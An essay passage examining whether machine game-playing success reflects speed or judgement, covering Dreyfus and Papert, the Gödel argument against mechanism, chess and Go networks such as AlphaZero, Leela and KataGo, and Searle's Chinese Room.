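Dreyfus found the same ability in language. He borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a researcher in machine translation. When a story about a child looking for his toy box says "the box was in the pen", readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought no program could work this out in general, since it would need an endless supply of facts about the world. Dreyfus added that even a complete list of facts would take too long to search. He also thought people's goals make words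 precise enough for the occasion. For example, "Stand near me" means something different when said to a child in a crowd than when said to a fellow scientist at a nuclear test site.

Dreyfus thought that intelligence, though not beyond every possible machine, was beyond digital computers except where they could succeed by counting out alternatives or following exact rules. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) traced the opposite belief to Plato, who held that people who cannot state what they know in explicit definitions do not really know it. By that standard, a cook who works by taste has no knowledge of cooking, and Klein's nurses have no knowledge of infection until an interviewer helps them put it into words.

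The book also gave the body a larger role. In its preface, the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger remarks that Dreyfus saw digital computers as limited more by their lack of a body than by their lack of a mind. A person with a body starts with a meaningful whole and picks it apart only when necessary, whereas a computer has to build the whole out of separate facts and somehow determine which of them matter.

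### Papert's reply

*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) was a furious reply. Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, where Dreyfus also taught, objected first to the use of introspection. He argued that we can learn little about how the brain works from how thinking feels, and even less about how a machine must work to get the same result. For example, when he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign that his retina was a mosaic of separate cells.

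Papert also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm as the failure of all algorithms. Dreyfus assumed, for example, that a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. But if the list is in alphabetical order, a program can look at the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the item, and repeat. This finds one item among a million in about 20 steps.

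Papert called another mistake the "superhuman human fallacy". Dreyfus had pointed out that endless facts might affect a horse race, such as whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that left some of them out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert agreed but said the same is true of any person, since nobody considers everything.

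Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert later arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and it beat him easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but Papert replied that if good amateur play counted as significant progress, Dreyfus's method for finding the limits of computers was unreliable, and if it didn't, Dreyfus had shown only that computers would not be superhuman.

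Papert also asked what would happen if computers had a thousand or a million times the capacity. Dreyfus had no answer, because he thought people and computers differed in kind, while Papert thought the difference was at least partly one of quantity. Papert turned out to be right about chess, since Deep Blue reached world-champion level mostly by counting out. But this doesn't show that people play that way. Chase and Simon described masters as seeing the right area of the board before they calculate, which is close to what Dreyfus meant by zeroing in, even though Simon was one of the people he criticized most.

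### What learned networks leave of Dreyfus's case

The programs that Dreyfus criticised mostly looked for features chosen by a programmer, applied explicit rules or searched through lists of possibilities. Trained neural networks don't fit this description. They develop their own features during training. A survey that Dreyfus quotes had described this as the most important kind of learning still missing from AI. A single forward pass also doesn't try possibilities one after another. Language models usually have no trouble with sentences like the one about the pen, though nobody has given them a list of pen and box sizes.

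Neural networks run on digital computers, and every multiplication in them follows an exact rule, but these rules can be about numbers that have no obvious connection to chess pieces. Dreyfus was right that no list of rules about rooks and pawns captures what a chess master sees. He was wrong to conclude that no digital computer could do anything similar.

Dreyfus's argument about the situation holds up better. He thought that what is relevant depends on what people need and are trying to do. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he noted that a teacher who points at a table and says "brown" could mean its colour, its shape or the kind of object it is. A child can tell which only by sharing some of the teacher's interests. Language models learn a great deal about human interests from text written by people who have them, but the models themselves don't need shelter or company. A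 person asked to free up space on a computer would hesitate to delete the only copy of the family photographs, even if nobody had mentioned them. An AI agent may well have learned to hesitate too, but it has to infer what matters from other people's descriptions. Nobody knows how well this can work, especially in situations that few people have written about.

The argument about the body is harder to defend in its general form now that programs without bodies play chess and translate well. It remains plausible for physical skills and for anything people learn by handling things and never put into words. Even there, it may not separate people from machines permanently. Dreyfus conceded that one could in principle build an artificial agent with a body from parts sufficiently like human ones, and doubted only that a digital computer could control it. Papert thought this was a question for engineers.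 Dreyfus had argued that a digitally controlled robot arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong, and Papert answered that working out whether an arm can reach a ball in time is a routine calculation.

### Turing on intuition and patience

Dreyfus's argument was about everyday skills, but a separate argument concerns mathematics. It starts from formal systems, which consist of a fixed list of axioms and exact rules for deriving theorems from them. A machine can check every step of a proof in such a system. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel showed that if a formal system covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial, then it cannot prove some true statements about whole numbers.

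In his 1938 doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity. Intuition is the ability to make spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning, and Turing noted that these judgements are often but not always correct. Ingenuity is the ability to arrange statements and diagrams so that each intuitive step is easy to accept. Someone who proves a hard theorem in forty obvious steps needs ingenuity to find the steps and intuition to see that each one is obvious.

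Finding a proof in a formal system can be done without ingenuity. A machine can list every possible proof, starting with the shortest, until it reaches a proof of the desired theorem. In Turing's words, "ingenuity is replaced by patience". In principle, speed can replace patience, but the number of possible proofs grows so fast with their length that the search is usually hopeless in practice.

Intuition is harder to remove. Gödel had shown that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Turing therefore considered adding the statement that the system is consistent as a new axiom. The resulting stronger system cannot prove its own consistency either, so one can add another axiom, and continue even beyond infinitely many additions. Turing showed that every true statement that all whole numbers have some machine-checkable property becomes provable at some stage. But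 the later stages need complicated descriptions, and no mechanical method can always tell whether a description is legitimate. That judgement can be as hard as the original problem, so one still needs intuition to make it.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas concluded from Gödel's work that the mind is not a machine, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it goes like this:

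1. Suppose that a machine can prove exactly the arithmetical statements that a human mathematician can prove. Call its formal system F.
2. Gödel's method produces a statement, G, that is true if and only if F cannot prove it.
3. If F proved G, then F could also verify that it had done so, which would amount to proving the denial of G. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true.
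4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning, and so can see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the first step. Since this works for any machine, no machine can match the mathematician.

If this were right, no amount of speed would close the gap. A machine made a billion times faster would prove each of its theorems sooner, but it would still not prove G, because G is not one of them. In chess, the same speed-up would let it search a few moves further ahead.

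The standard objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that the fourth step assumes too much. The third step shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that much itself. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. That may be reasonable to claim for a short list of familiar axioms, but here F stands for everything a mathematician could ever prove, and a description of it might be as complicated as a brain. To know that F is consistent, mathematicians would have to know that all their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction.

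Lucas replied that an inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people don't believe just anything, and look for the mistake when they find a contradiction. That is true, but a machine could also withdraw statements that conflict. Penrose held that mathematicians' errors are slips that they can correct, and that their best methods are sound beyond doubt. Gottlob Frege's work gives some reason to doubt this. He based his account of arithmetic on axioms he had thought about for years, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

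The objection leaves open the possibility that a mathematician is equivalent to some consistent machine but cannot prove that this machine is consistent. It does not prove that minds are machines. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a similar conclusion in 1967, suggesting that people might be machines without being able to find out which ones. Gödel himself thought his theorem implied that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve, or both.

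Turing discussed the argument in his 1950 paper. He admitted that any particular machine would fail to answer some questions, but saw no proof that the human intellect is free of similar limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that finding a question one machine can't answer doesn't show that a person is better than all machines, since another machine might answer it. Papert made a related point against Dreyfus, that humans, like computers, have no method for deciding whether any given formula of standard logic is valid.

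I think the objection defeats the argument as a proof, because the argument relies on a kind of self-knowledge that nobody has shown people to have. The conclusion could still be true for another reason.

### Predictions about a machine that doesn't search

These views make different predictions about a machine that picks a good chess move by evaluating the position once, without searching, as some neural networks already do. Simon's account predicts that such a machine is possible if it learns in a regular environment with clear feedback. Chess offers both, since the rules never change and every game ends in a definite result. His account also predicts that the machine will do worse on positions unlike any it has learned from, much as the master lost his advantage on the random boards.

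If Dreyfus's 1965 argument is right, a digital computer could not choose a good move without counting out, because that requires zeroing in. His argument about needs and situations implies something more modest: machines should develop good judgement first in games, where the rules define what counts as winning, and have more trouble sorting out a family's affairs.

Lucas and Penrose's argument requires only that each machine misses some mathematical truth that a mathematician could see. A machine could therefore prove one famous theorem after another without refuting the argument. It could also judge chess positions better than every grandmaster, since chess has a finite number of positions and an algorithm for perfect play exists in principle.

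## What have chess and Go shown about search and judgement?

Deep Blue beat Kasparov mostly by searching. IBM put its speed at about 200 million positions a second. Even at that rate it could not follow most lines to the end of the game, so it also needed a way to judge the positions where it stopped. Its engineers, with advice from grandmasters, wrote a long formula that gave points for extra pieces, a safe king and many other features. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) attribute the superhuman strength of early chess engines to computing power, which let them consider vastly more lines than a person can (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*). The engines' knowledge of chess came from people. Speed therefore largely explains Deep Blue's win.

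The same approach failed in Go. The game offers so many moves at each turn that faster chips let a program look only slightly further ahead, and nobody managed to write a good formula for judging a position. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, replaced the formula with neural networks. Its policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability that reflects how promising the move looks. Its value network estimates who will win from that position.

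In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. According to DeepMind, in an earlier match it had examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. Move 37 of the second game against Lee became famous because the commentators first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose it about once in 10,000 times. Schut and colleagues note that people still discuss the move as an example of knowledge that only the machine had. It could equally have come from calculation, and one move isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

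AlphaZero, DeepMind's next program, was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, then the leading conventional engine, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so search speed alone does not decide chess games.

AlphaZero examined fewer positions than Stockfish but did no less arithmetic. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, put one evaluation by AlphaZero's policy network at about 1.8 billion operations. At 60,000 positions a second, that comes to roughly 100 trillion operations a second. Stockfish at the time used a handwritten formula that took very little computation per position. So AlphaZero was also very fast, but it used its speed to judge each position well instead of examining more of them. Stockfish has since adopted a small neural network.

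### How two networks guide a search

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, shows how search and judgement work together. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes its method. The search builds a tree of positions, adding one at a time. The policy network suggests which moves to explore, and the value network estimates the result from each new position. The search gives more visits to moves that look promising or have turned out well. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

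In a simplified version of the standard rule, the next visit goes to the move with the highest

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, and P is the probability the policy network gives it. n is the number of times the search has visited the move, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

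Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.55, so it scores 0.61. Move B has a probability of 0.2, 10 visits and an average value of 0.50, so it scores 0.68 and gets the next visit, although A has the higher average value. A queen sacrifice with a probability of 0.01, no visits and a starting value of 0.40 scores 0.50, so the search doesn't try it yet. Its score rises as N grows, reaching 0.60 after 400 visits. By then A and B have lost most of their bonus, and the search visits the sacrifice. If the value network then rates the resulting position highly, many more visits follow.

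A good policy network therefore saves a huge amount of work. But if the network rates the best move as unlikely, the search can take a long time to try it, though a faster search gets to it sooner.

Even a very large search helps little if the program misjudges the positions at the end of each line. Monroe and Chalmers describe a computer tournament game in which Leela, in a lost position, set up a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break through. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and scored the game +7, when +3 already means a better than 99 percent chance of winning. Its score stayed above +3 for over a hundred moves, but the game ended in a draw. Without any search, the largest network Monroe and Chalmers trained gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 percent and put the chance of a draw at 76 percent.

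Search struggles here because Stockfish was still ahead in material in every line it examined, and none went far enough to show that the extra material was useless. But Monroe and Chalmers chose this position to showcase their own network, and Stockfish easily beats such networks when they play without search.

### Playing without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess by judgement alone. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. They then trained a network with 270 million weights on the resulting 15.3 billion estimates, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and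 picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's replies.

The network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. AlphaZero with search solved 95.6 percent. Memorization cannot explain the network's score, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions had appeared in training.

Monroe and Chalmers's largest network picks a move from a single run on the position, without a separate run for each option. It plays slightly better than the network of Ruoss and colleagues, with about a thirtieth of the arithmetic. This result is very hard to reconcile with Dreyfus's 1965 view that a digital computer has to count out alternatives. It fits Simon's account, in which long practice with clear feedback produces quick recognition.

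A program of this kind also allows a clean test of the explanatory reading. If Deep Blue ran on chips a thousand times slower, with the same time per move, it would search two to four fewer moves ahead, depending on how well it prunes, and would play much worse. The network, slowed by the same factor, would take longer and might run out of time, but it would choose exactly the same move.

How good the moves are depends on whom one asks. Chess ratings predict results, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent. Ruoss and colleagues entered their network in blitz games, which are very short, on Lichess. Its rating was 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. They offer three possible reasons:

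- People usually resign hopeless positions, while programs play on, and this network is bad at finishing games. When several moves all win, it gives them nearly the same prediction. With no memory of its earlier moves, it may switch from one winning plan to another until it draws or even loses.
- People and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, so the two sets of ratings may not be on the same scale.
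- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, and programs may punish them more reliably than people do.

To reduce the first problem, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves once the game was practically won. The network therefore had some help from search, but only after it had built a winning position.

The networks' level against people has been called "grandmaster". In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think that goes beyond the evidence. Ratings on chess websites run well above those from ordinary tournaments, and none of these networks has played people in slow games, where opponents have time to find the networks' mistakes. This caution seems right, and "master" is still an impressive level for a program that never considers its opponent's replies.

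Search still adds a lot of playing strength. In Ruoss and colleagues' engine tournament, AlphaZero and Leela each played in three versions. One played the move its policy network ranked highest, one played the move that led to the best position according to its value network, and one used both networks in a search of 400 steps.

| Rating among engines | Policy network only | Value network only | Both, with search |
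|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Searching for 400 steps made Leela 440 points stronger than the better of the two networks, so the version without search would score about 7 percent in a match between them. Stockfish, with a second and a half per position, reached a rating of 2935. The comparison is rough, since the programs differ in training and in how much of the game's history they are given. But 400 steps is hardly brute force, since searching every move and every reply in a typical position would already take more than 1,200.

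Programs that play without search are weakest when they need to see many moves ahead. Miłosz and colleagues tested the strongest available network on positions with a forced checkmate. It found 99.9 percent of mates in one, 77 percent of mates in four and 58 percent of mates in five. A program that searches has much less trouble with these positions, because forced sequences leave few lines to examine.

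### A better puzzle solver that plays worse

Chess puzzles are a convenient way to test a network, but Miłosz and colleagues found that they don't measure how well it judges positions in general. They trained one copy of Leela's network further on puzzles alone, excluding the test puzzles. Its accuracy on the test rose from 93.85 to 96.80 percent, and on the hardest puzzles from 60 to 68 percent, by far the largest gains in their experiments.

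The same copy became much weaker in complete games. Its rating fell by 258 points, and it won 169 games, drew 101 and lost 730 against the network it started from.

Miłosz and colleagues blame the choice of practice positions. Every puzzle contains a winning move, usually a forceful one, but most positions in a game do not, so a player who always looks for a brilliant sacrifice will solve more puzzles but lose more games. Other copies learned by playing against themselves, so they practised on positions from their own games. The best of these gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8, and about one percentage point on the puzzles.

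The result supports Simon's idea that recognition depends on what the learner has seen, much as a master's memory for chess positions fails on random boards. It also suggests caution about relying on any single test, because the copy that lost 73 percent of its games would have looked like the biggest success if the experiment had stopped at the puzzles.

### Is training just stored speed?

Defenders of the speed claim can reasonably reply that the network picks a move without search only because fast machines did the searching during training. On this view, the network's skill still comes from speed, so removing search during play changes nothing important.

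The amount of computation used in training supports their view. Producing the Stockfish estimates used by Ruoss and colleagues would take a single processor 8,864 days, or about 24 years. Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest network on 500 million games that an earlier network had played against itself. Each game had about 200 positions, and the program searched 600 steps per move, which makes about 60 trillion steps. The training target also comes from search. Leela's policy network learns to predict what share of the search's visits each move will receive, which brings its first guess closer to the search's conclusion. The next search starts from that better guess, and its results are used to train the network further.

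So speed was necessary, because nobody could have built these networks on the computers of 1997, let alone by hand. It is less clear that "stored" speed is the right description. It would fit a table of answers, since the machine would only be looking up work it had already done. But the network is given positions that no one has analysed. It also has only 270 million weights for 15.3 billion estimates, more than 50 for each weight, so it cannot simply store them all. The weights have to capture regularities that carry over to new positions.

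The copy that practised on puzzles and the copies that played against themselves began from the same network and went through the same 2,000 training steps, yet they ended about 270 points apart. If training stored only speed, the same amount of it should have produced about the same strength.

The design of the network matters too. Monroe and Chalmers compared three ways for a small network to represent the relations between squares on the board. For a bishop, a distant square on its diagonal matters more than an adjacent square off it, and the most flexible method let the network learn such relations. With that method, the network predicted the search's top move 59.3 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent with the simplest method. Doubling the network's size would have raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points.

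The reply would also discount human judgement, which its defenders do not intend. A grandmaster's quick judgement comes from many thousands of hours of play and study. Calling that judgement stored time, and concluding that grandmasters beat beginners only because they have put in more hours, would leave out what they learned. If people can acquire judgement through practice, a machine's fast practice does not show that it acquired something other than judgement.

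Machines still need far more practice than people. The version of AlphaZero in the engine tournament had trained on 44 million games, while someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. Defenders of the speed explanation can fairly say that the machine makes up for slow learning with fast practice, but the original claim was about why it wins, not how it became good.

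### Look-ahead inside a single pass

A network used without a search program might still do something like search internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's policy network. The network has 15 layers, and each layer has a separate list of numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, so researchers can investigate which square holds the information that a decision depends on.

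Researchers collected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn can take it, and the pawn's capture lets White's rook give checkmate. The knight move makes sense only to a player who has seen the rook move, which comes two turns later.

In the first experiment, Jenner and colleagues changed a small detail of the position so that the best move was no longer best. They ran the network on both versions and copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original one. If this lowered the probability the network gave to the right move, that square must have held information the network used to choose it. Copying the numbers for the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In a middle layer, the effect was equivalent on average to cutting the probability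 of the right move from 50 to 13 percent. The largest effect from an unrelated square was less than a third of that, measured in log odds.

Next they traced how the information moves. In one part of the twelfth layer, a single number controls how much information passes from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting it to zero did more damage than zeroing all the other 4,095 numbers in that part at once. In over a tenth of the puzzles, it was enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less.

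Finally, they trained a simple program to predict the square where the third move would land from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 percent of the time. The same kind of program was right only 15 percent of the time on a network with random weights, so the program was not working out the answer by itself.

The network learned this look-ahead without being programmed to, because it helped to predict good moves. A single pass through the network seems to involve both recognition and calculation, which blurs the distinction that Simon and Dreyfus both relied on. Ruoss and colleagues found a hint of look-ahead in their own networks. With the total number of weights held fixed, deeper networks generally did better, up to about 16 layers. Each layer can build on the results of the one before, so extra layers may allow more steps of look-ahead.

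Jenner and colleagues' evidence for look-ahead has limits. They chose puzzles that seemed to require it, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply did not capture the piece that had just moved. They followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would. They also don't know exactly how the look-ahead works.

### The right move, then a safer one

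Sandmann and colleagues found that the same network sometimes reaches the right move in an earlier layer and then plays a different one. Their technique shows which move the network would play if it stopped after a given layer. Moves from the early layers tend to be simple captures, and the playing strength rises from a rating of about 600 after the first layer to 2268 at the end.

In many puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first in a middle or late layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87 percent of them and leads to checkmate in almost half, but the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Repeating the experiments of Jenner and colleagues confirmed that the look-ahead still works in these positions. In 97 percent of the puzzles, the part of the network that estimates the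 result rates the position after the correct move more highly than the position after the move the network plays.

They attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. Giving away a queen is nearly always a blunder in ordinary games, so avoiding it usually helps the network. In a puzzle, the same preference can make the network reject a queen sacrifice that leads to checkmate.

To test this, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal numbers, just before the final layer, in a direction that reduced the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved. Shifts in random directions helped far less. Some of the newly solved puzzles had not been solved by any layer before, so the change did more than recover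 answers that earlier layers had found. The researchers tested only one network, and they measured "safety" with formulas from an old version of Stockfish, which may not match what the network represents.

Miłosz and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger network. When it chose a wrong move in a puzzle, the right one was its second choice 71 percent of the time. Their further training often moved such near misses to first place, but it never did so for a solution the network had ranked sixth or lower.

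Leela can also recover the forgotten moves by searching for enough steps, though its preference for safety makes this take longer. Extra speed can therefore repair this fault in judgement. But a lack of speed did not cause the fault, since the network had already done the necessary work, and a single change in its preferences fixed most of the failures with no extra computing time.

### What four grandmasters learned

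If AlphaZero beats people only because it calculates more, it should have little to teach them, because a grandmaster cannot learn to examine 60,000 positions a second. Schut and colleagues distinguish this advantage from superhuman knowledge, which people can learn. They define such knowledge as new ideas or new ways of using familiar ones.

The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal numbers that correspond to a plan, such as gaining space on both sides of the board. They kept a pattern only if it helped another program choose AlphaZero's moves and was easier to describe using positions from AlphaZero's games than using positions from human games. Then they picked chess positions that illustrated each pattern.

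Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same patterns. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores are anonymous.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Likely number of positions |
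|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

In one position, AlphaZero moves its bishop forward to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreats the bishop. The grandmaster chose the natural move, which puts the bishop on its final square at once. Much later, the pawn's advance has weakened the enemy king just enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen and still stand better. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". This player found none of AlphaZero's moves at first, but found two of four in new positions with the same theme.

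All four grandmasters improved, and their total rose from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to about 24. This is encouraging but far from conclusive. The fourth grandmaster got only one more position right. The second set of positions may have been easier than the first, and the study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's analysis. The players may also have learned to guess AlphaZero's moves without learning why they are good. With another pattern, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson and missed one after it.

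Computing power and knowledge are also hard to separate completely. AlphaZero can play into complicated positions that a tired person would sensibly avoid, and it may have discovered some of its ideas only because it could calculate so much. Schut and colleagues make this point, and add that people can still learn an idea that took a great deal of calculation to find. The study therefore gives some evidence that AlphaZero's advantage is partly knowledge, but it doesn't show how large that part is.

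### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

Go supplies the best evidence on the other side. Years after AlphaGo, researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program far stronger than any person. The new program learned to steer KataGo into a type of position that KataGo misjudged. It did not learn to play well, and ordinary amateurs could beat it.

In the best-known version, the attacker lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A competent human player would notice the danger many moves earlier. A strong amateur studied the method and used it to beat top programs without computer help during the games.

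The programs lost even though they examined far more positions than the amateur did. Giving them more time made the attack harder but did not reliably stop it. Their value networks evaluated the ring wrongly, so the search kept returning the wrong answer for a long time, much as Stockfish did with the fortress.

Developers then added positions of this type to KataGo's training. Researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different network design. These changes worked well against the attacks they were meant to stop, but newly trained attackers still found ways to win. Chess programs may have similar gaps. Ruoss and colleagues say they cannot rule out that people who played their network often enough would find its weaknesses.

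Defenders of the deflationary reading conclude that KataGo never understood what it means to surround a group, a concept fundamental to Go. It had learned judgements that work in the positions strong players reach but fail in positions they avoid. It is hard to imagine a human professional failing in this way.

But the contest was not quite equal, because the attacker could play an enormous number of games against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and nobody can search for a grandmaster's blind spots in that way. People do have blind spots, as optical illusions show, but after falling for the trick once or twice, a professional would work out what had happened and watch for rings of every shape. KataGo's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it can keep losing to the same trick.

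## What separates carrying out an algorithm from understanding it?

Two pupils, Ruth and Colin, work out 47 × 36 on paper, and both get 1,692. They multiply 6 by 7 to get 42, write down the 2 and carry the 4. Then they multiply 6 by 4 to get 24 and add the carried 4 to get 28, so the first row is 282. They multiply 47 by 3 in the same way to get 141, write it one place further to the left, and add the two rows.

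When the teacher asks why they carried the 4, Colin answers that this is how you do it. Ruth answers that 42 ones are 4 tens and 2 ones, so the 4 belongs with the tens. She can also explain that the second row is shifted because the 3 in 36 means 30, which makes the row 1,410. When a classmate gets 423, Ruth knows it must be wrong because 40 × 30 is already 1,200, and she soon finds that the classmate forgot the shift and added 282 to 141.

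Ruth can also adapt the method to base 8, where each place is worth eight times the place to its right. Six sevens are still forty-two, but forty-two is 5 eights and 2 ones, so she writes the 2 and carries the 5. In base 8, 47 × 36 is 2222. She knows when the method does not apply, too. If someone writes 1 hour 47 minutes as 1.47 and multiplies by 3, the usual rules give 4.41, but the right answer is 5 hours 21 minutes, because an hour has sixty minutes.

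Both pupils execute the algorithm, meaning they produce its output by carrying out its steps. Only Ruth grasps it, meaning she can say why its steps work, predict, adapt and repair it, and tell when it does not apply. Grasping an algorithm is separate from executing it quickly, since Colin may well finish before Ruth, and a pocket calculator will be faster than both.

Colin gets the right answer without knowing why the steps produce it, so he is a mild case of what premise 3 of the speed claim describes. The deflationary reading is stronger: a machine that only carries out steps never understands anything. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher John Searle.

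### Searle in the Chinese Room

Searle published his thought experiment in 1980. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* presents it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English.
2. People outside pass in more symbols. Unknown to him, these are questions in Chinese.
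3. The book tells him which symbols to hand back. Its rules mention only the shapes of the symbols, never their meaning.
4. The rules are so good that the people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker.
5. Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
6. A computer that runs the same program has nothing that Searle lacks. So running the program is not enough to make it understand Chinese either.

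A Soviet science fiction story had used a similar idea in 1961. In it, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, do small calculations on binary numbers and pass the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system, including the book and his notes, might. Searle answered that if he memorised the book and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger".

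This answer has a gap. Suppose the people outside ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is and what the speaker had for breakfast. The philosopher David Cole points out that the replies will come from the program and won't give Searle's height or breakfast. They would suggest a second person with different memories and opinions. If there is such a person, Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no more evidence about that person than Colin's ignorance is about Ruth. This doesn't establish that anyone in the room understands Chinese, only that we can't find out by asking Searle.

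### A magnet in a dark room

Searle would take a very long time to produce an answer, thousands of years per token if his book described a modern language model. Several critics think the scenario persuades people mainly because it is so slow.

Churchland and Churchland (1990) argue in *Could a Machine Think?* that the Chinese Room may seem to contain no understanding only because people know too little about understanding to recognise it. They compare this to a sceptic who doubts the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The sceptic pumps a magnet up and down in a dark room, which produces electromagnetic waves, and concludes that they can't be light because the room stays dark. But the magnet moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10^15, for the human eye to detect the waves. The psychologist Steven Pinker applied the example to speed.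 He thought Searle had slowed the computation down so far that people no longer see it as understanding.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that takes a week to work out that a car is coming is not intelligent in any way that helps it, however good its reasoning.

As Churchland and Churchland acknowledge, Searle insisted that speed has nothing to do with understanding. In a later paper, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argues that a program consists only of rules about the form of symbols, whereas thoughts are about something, so a program by itself cannot make a mind. A faster computer shuffles more symbols per second, but on this view none of them gains a meaning. Searle accepted that people can partially understand a language, as he did German, but he said the computer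 understood nothing.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks Searle never properly answered the suggestion that running the program might create a second mind, but he agrees with Searle about speed. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would still think we understood our own languages. Maudlin and Searle seem to be right. Colin won't discover why the carry works by doing his sums faster, and Ruth would still know why if she took all afternoon. Dennett's point is also correct, but it is about being able to act in time, which is one meaning of "intelligent" and a poor match for "understands".

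The magnet example also supports Searle on this point. The slow waves in the dark room are already the same kind of thing as light, and a faster magnet would only make them visible. If understanding worked like that, a fast computer would understand only if the slow room already did, at least faintly. But Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the room understands no Chinese. They think its program does the wrong kind of computation, unlike the brain's parallel networks.

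Their real objection is to Searle's premise that manipulating symbols by their form can never be sufficient for meaning, which they say is almost the same statement as his conclusion. The philosopher David Chalmers mocked the argument with a recipe. A recipe is only a string of symbols and has no crumbliness, but it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody can make a crumbly cake by following one. The result depends on what happens when a person or machine carries out the instructions.

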